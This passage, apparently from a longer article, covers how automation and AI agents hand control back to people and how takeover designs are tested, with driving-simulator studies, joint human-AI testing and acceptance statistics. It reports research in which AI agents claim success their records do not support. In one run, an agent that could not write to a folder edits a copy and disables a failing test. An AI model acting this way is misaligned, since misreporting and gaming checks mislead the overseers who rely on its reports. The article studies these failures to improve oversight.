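Chen and colleagues found similar gaps in the tickets their agents wrote when escalating. As judged by a language model, almost all the tickets named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had checked. The ticket form may be partly responsible. As the researchers describe it, the form has fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempts to recover, the help needed and when work can resume, but no separate field for completed work. Adding fields for progress,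 pending effects, assumptions and how to undo changes would be easy, and the software that runs the agent could fill in some of them from its own records.

A person returning to several agents also needs a short overview. In the Magentic-UI study, participants ran three tasks at once. Four said it was easy to understand a task's state when they came back to it, and two found it difficult. One of those two said it was hard to go back if they missed the right moment to check. Two participants suggested adding a summary of where each task stood.

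### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

A handback depends on the agent stopping, but an agent that has misunderstood the situation may not detect that it should stop. In a December 2025 talk, Woods applied Norbert Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines to AI agents, which can do harm by taking actions that are correct only in their own model of the world.

Woods expects this to get worse as agents improve, because people give capable agents more authority and each mistake then has larger consequences. He describes such systems as "strong and wrong". He adds that modern software is layered and interconnected, so an agent's mistake can affect seemingly unrelated people and programs. He therefore thinks someone must be able to recognise when an agent has misjudged the situation and redirect the agent in time. He also argues that developers overestimate how competent their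 algorithms are and underestimate how often exceptions occur in the real world.

In the migration, for example, the agent assumed that accounts without a country were British. If it also wrote a check that relied on the same assumption, all 1,150 accounts passed. A person who knows that the company recently bought an Irish competitor might spot the mistake immediately, but only if the handback states the assumption.

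Woods's talk is an argument rather than a test of language models, but Trinh and colleagues saw much the same thing. Confusing databases led agents to settle on the wrong table or definition and then build plausible but incorrect answers on it.

The results from Chen and colleagues are more encouraging. The agents in their experiment usually had evidence that they were stuck but often failed to act on it, and an outside program or a person can check that evidence too. Designers should therefore distinguish mismatches that appear in the agent's records, which they can monitor, from those that don't, which require an independent source of information. In the migration, that source could be a sample of invoices checked by someone who knows the customers.

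### Do agents now supply the commentary Norman wanted?

Norman wanted automation that would comment on its growing difficulties as a first officer would, but in 1989 no machine could do this. Language models can now describe their work in ordinary sentences, at any level of detail, and answer questions about it. This removes much of the obstacle he saw, but the commentary also has to be accurate and include the right things.

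Some evidence is encouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its questions are somewhat related to real uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The tickets in Chen's study were also reliable about the obstacle itself.

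But the same study found agents claiming success that their own records did not support. Trinh and colleagues found that some agents held wrong beliefs without noticing any gap, while others detected a lot of uncertainty and made the errors anyway. So an agent's confident report is weak evidence that its work is correct, and an agent that expresses doubt will not necessarily stop. These studies mostly examined what agents asked and did, so they are much less informative about whether agents' stated confidence is accurate.

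An agent can also explain too much. Three of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI found its written reasoning too long, and several wanted more pictures and less text. Norman had warned against automation that behaves like a nagging back-seat driver, and long written explanations of every click are not much better.

Agents can also write a great deal without saying that they are working around a problem. In one of Chen's runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a program but could not write to the program's folder. It edited a throwaway copy and disabled the failing test. Someone who followed only the test results could have thought the work was improving, much as the 747's crew saw level wings while the autopilot was reaching the limit of what it could correct.

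A useful commentary would therefore cover effort as well as results. The software that runs the agent can count retries, workarounds and departures from the plan without relying on the model's description of them. During the migration, it might report that the last three batches each needed more attempts than the one before. This would give someone a reason to look before the agent stopped, although, like the first officer's remark, it would not identify the fault.

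## Testing whether people can take over

Engineers can check much of a takeover design without users, including how early a warning sounds and whether a car stops when nobody responds. But the people who have to take over will often be inattentive and not expecting a failure, so a realistic test has to recreate both conditions.

### A test plan

The test team first chooses which failures to test. Accident and incident records supply many, such as silent compensation and unnoticed mode changes, and recordings from the road can add others. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers from level 2 driving and labelled 323 as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle on the video was missing from the recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. It is unclear from the recordings whether the carmaker's own system had the same problem. Still, a test of a level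 2 car should include a case where the car fails to detect a vehicle and issues no takeover request.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) studied how drivers return to driving after texting. It used a small group of mostly young students on a straight, empty road, and lists these among its limitations. A carmaker could learn little from such a study about a 70-year-old owner in heavy traffic. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating* includes how to brief participants among the decisions researchers have to make. It makes sense to tell participants only what a buyer would learn, because someone who has just had takeover requests carefully explained is better prepared than most owners.

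Next, the automation has to work well for long enough that people stop expecting trouble. Half an hour seems a reasonable minimum, given Mackworth's results on vigilance, and weeks would be better for a system that people use every day. Then comes one disruption, at a moment the participants cannot predict. The team measures four things:

| Stage | What to record | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
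| Detection | When the person first reacts, and who never does | The eyes are on the road but the mind is elsewhere |
| Diagnosis | What the person thinks failed, in their own words straight afterwards | A leading question supplies the answer |
| Action | The first input, its direction and its strength | A fast turn of the wheel takes the car towards a motorcycle |
| Recovery | The closest approach to a hazard, and the time until the car is stable | The car is steady, but the driver thinks it still controls the speed |

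The questions about diagnosis should wait until the person has recovered. Pausing the simulator to ask them earlier would spoil the remaining measurements by giving the person time to think.

### The first surprise and the tenth

By the tenth takeover, a participant knows what the signal sounds like, what usually causes it and what to do, but during the first they have to work all this out while the car approaches the hazard. Zhang's meta-analysis found that drivers respond faster once they have been through a takeover. Gomaa and colleagues warned that the reaction times they measured might be shorter than those on real roads, where people drive for longer without having to intervene. They lengthened the automated stretches in one experiment, but some participants could still predict roughly when the takeover would come.

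Each person can face an unexpected takeover for the first time only once, which makes this kind of test expensive. A fair comparison of two warnings, for example, needs two groups of people. Later trials with the same people show how much practice helps. If most people fail the first time and succeed from the third time on, training might solve the problem for pilots or plant operators. Car owners rarely get such training, so their first attempt matters more.

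### Why reaction time alone misleads

Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance disengaged. Measuring from disengagement would give these drivers a negative reaction time. When the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds after disengagement to resolve. A conflict counted as resolved when the car stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. They estimated that about a quarter of these conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

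What happens in those seconds depends on how hard the driver brakes. Wang and Zhou give a formula for how the time to collision (TTC) changes:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $c$ is the closing speed and $b$ is how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The table shows what happens if the driver brakes at once and keeps $b$ constant.

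| Extra braking, $b$ | Time to collision at first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | Falls | Hits the vehicle at a relative speed of 23 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | Falls | Stops closing with 5 m left |
| 4 m/s² | Rises | Stops closing with 17.5 m left |

All three drivers have the same reaction time. The second driver's case also shows that a falling time to collision does not always mean the driver is failing, so the team has to keep recording until the conflict is over.

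### Ten measures of the same takeover

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured takeovers in ten ways, covering response efficiency, user experience and driving safety. They appear to have used the same simulator experiment as the work on adaptive time budgets, in which 57 drivers each did nine takeovers. They analysed 466 of these 513 takeovers.

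The researchers used a machine learning model to test what predicts a good takeover. They first gave it driver characteristics such as age, experience, trust and driving style, then added situation awareness, spare capacity or both. *Spare capacity* is how far a driver's ability exceeds what the task demands. The researchers estimated situation awareness and spare capacity from questionnaires and eye movements. The table shows how much each addition reduced the model's prediction error, compared with using driver characteristics alone.

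| Measure | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | Not significant |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | Not significant |
| Time to first conscious input | 6% | 12% |
| Feeling of having enough time | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived risk | 13% | 26% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16% | 37% |
| Shortest time to collision | Not significant | Not significant |
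| Largest steering angle | Not significant | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | Not significant | 14% |
| Hardest braking | Not significant | 13% |

Drivers with more situation awareness looked up and pressed the button sooner. Drivers with less spare capacity took longer to begin driving consciously, then steered, accelerated and braked more abruptly. A test that timed only the button press would therefore miss most of what spare capacity predicts. But neither factor improved the prediction of the shortest time to collision, the measure closest to an actual crash.

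The large figures for perceived risk and satisfaction are less impressive than they look, because drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover, in the same questionnaire that asked how satisfied they were. Someone who has just handled a lane change badly will probably rate both their ability and their satisfaction low. A car also could not use the ratings of ability and difficulty to decide whether a driver was ready, since drivers gave them only after the takeover.

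Satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. Drivers who were more satisfied with the takeover tended to be confident risk-takers who spent less time looking at their mirrors. Designers can use satisfaction ratings to learn whether people like a takeover, but they need other evidence that it is safe.

The researchers left out 16 takeovers because the driver had taken control before the request or had forgotten to press the button that switched to manual driving. This is reasonable in a study of what predicts performance, but an acceptance test is meant to find failures such as a forgotten button press, and leaving them out would make the design look better than it is.

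These drivers had practised and expected a request within a minute, so the study is better evidence of how practised drivers differ than of how an owner would respond to a first, unexpected request.

### Simulators and real roads

A simulator lets researchers stage the same crash for every participant without hurting anyone, but the takeover times they measure may not match those on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated a short average from manufacturers' road tests, but the drivers and situations differed from those in the published studies, so the average cannot show whether simulator times are accurate. Takeover times may also depend on the type of simulator. The model in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* predicted shorter times for high-fidelity simulators than for simpler ones. It also predicted that urgency would slow drivers in the high-fidelity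 simulators, a result its developers considered implausible and could not explain.

Simulators may be better at ranking designs than at measuring them. *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator* tested an assistant that helps drivers pass a series of green lights. The assistant reduced speeding in the simulator and, by a smaller amount, on the road. None of the measures had the same values in both settings. If takeovers follow this pattern, a simulator could show that one warning works better than another without showing that 7 seconds of warning is enough. But the experiment did not test takeovers, and researchers would still need to check that a simulator ranks designs correctly. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports little agreement on how to do that.

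Road recordings have different limitations. Wang and Zhou's drivers faced real traffic and a real risk of injury. But most takeovers at level 2 happen without a request, so there is no obvious moment to start timing the response. The recordings also cannot show what a driver had understood. Users of openpilot, a driver assistance system that people can add to their own cars, volunteered many of the recordings, and they may know more about automation than most car owners.

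On a test track, participants can ride in a moving car and believe it is driving itself, while a second driver hidden in the back controls it. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, published by the German inspection company DEKRA, calls for more trips in real vehicles under experimental conditions. It also describes results in which four people did not even try to take control.

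It makes sense to test dangerous failures and make early comparisons in a simulator, then repeat the milder failures on a track with new participants. After release, the carmaker can check the results against recordings from customers' cars.

### Testing the person and the machine together

A person and a machine may each do well alone but badly together. In *joint activity testing*, testers check for this by giving people easy and hard problems with automation that is sometimes right, sometimes mediocre and sometimes wrong. They compare the results of the person alone, the machine alone and the pair, separately for each kind of case.

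In this invented example, a car steers and its driver supervises. The figures are failures per 1,000 encounters.

| Situation | Share of encounters | Driver alone | Car alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lane markings | 98% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Faded markings in rain | 1.9% | 10 | 200 | 8 |
| Old markings leading to a barrier | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 | 250 |

Over all encounters, the driver alone fails about 4.1 times per 1,000 and the pair about 1.4 times. This average favors the system, but it obscures the last row, where the pair fails 50 times as often as the driver would alone because the driver trusts the car. If those failures cause the worst crashes, the system might do more harm than good.

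Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University have used this method since 2020. They describe their largest study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in the study each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the other cases.

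Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages appear to give the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their unaided ratings for the two groups of patients. If they had rated emergencies at 7 and other patients at 3 without AI, doing 100% worse would mean rating an emergency at 3, the same as a patient who needed no urgent help.

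Participants working alone easily handled some of the cases that misled the algorithm. They could have corrected it, but they did not reliably recognise when it was wrong. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. In his 2025 slides, Woods described the results as a mix of helpful and harmful effects and said that explanations did not improve joint performance.

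The result about explanations may depend on the display. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Explanations shown before the prediction, or without such a prominent bar, might work differently, though not necessarily better. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view, and that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation.

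Other research on AI in medicine is more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found positive outcomes in 76 of 87 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. This is compatible with the Ohio State result, because a tool can help on average and still do great harm when it is wrong.

The nurses also never had to take over a task, since they made the final judgement throughout. The study is therefore evidence about whether people notice that a machine is wrong, which they must do before they can take over unprompted. It provides little evidence about how well they would then handle a car or an aircraft. It is also weak evidence about experienced staff, since it included only 12 licensed nurses.

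### When to accept a design

An average takeover time is a poor basis for accepting a design, just as it is for setting a time budget. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The people in the DEKRA report who never tried to take control have no takeover time, so they would not raise the average.

Acceptance criteria for a level 3 car might look like this:

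- For each failure, at least 99% of first-time users regain stable control within the time budget.
- Anyone who does not respond, forgets a step or needs help from the researcher counts as a failure.
- The 99% applies to the slowest group of intended users, in the hardest traffic and weather that the system accepts.
- When the automation is wrong, the pair does no worse than the driver alone, within a margin that the team sets before the test.
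- The fallback works in every trial where the person does nothing.

The 99% figure is an example. A car with an excellent fallback could tolerate more missed takeovers, while a level 2 car that depends entirely on its driver would need a stricter one.

Small tests cannot show that a design meets such a criterion. Suppose 60 people each experience the same failure once, and all of them take over successfully. To find the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the team asks which rate would produce 60 successes in a row only 5% of the time:

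$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

So even after a test with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about one in 20. At that rate, if customers had 10,000 such takeovers a month, roughly 490 would fail.

| Independent trials with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

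The trials have to be independent, and 60 takeovers by ten people would not be. In the extreme case where each person either always succeeds or always fails, those 60 trials give no more information than ten, and the possible failure rate rises to 26%. The numbers also apply only to one failure and one group of users, so testing five failures to the 1% level would take almost 1,500 people if each can be surprised only once.

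Few companies will do this before release, so they have to keep counting failed takeovers afterwards and be ready to restrict the system. A small test is much better at exposing a bad design than at confirming a good one. Suppose a manufacturer claims that only 1 takeover in 10,000 fails. If that were true, the chance of seeing any failures in 60 trials would be about 0.6%, so a single failure is a strong reason to doubt the claim.
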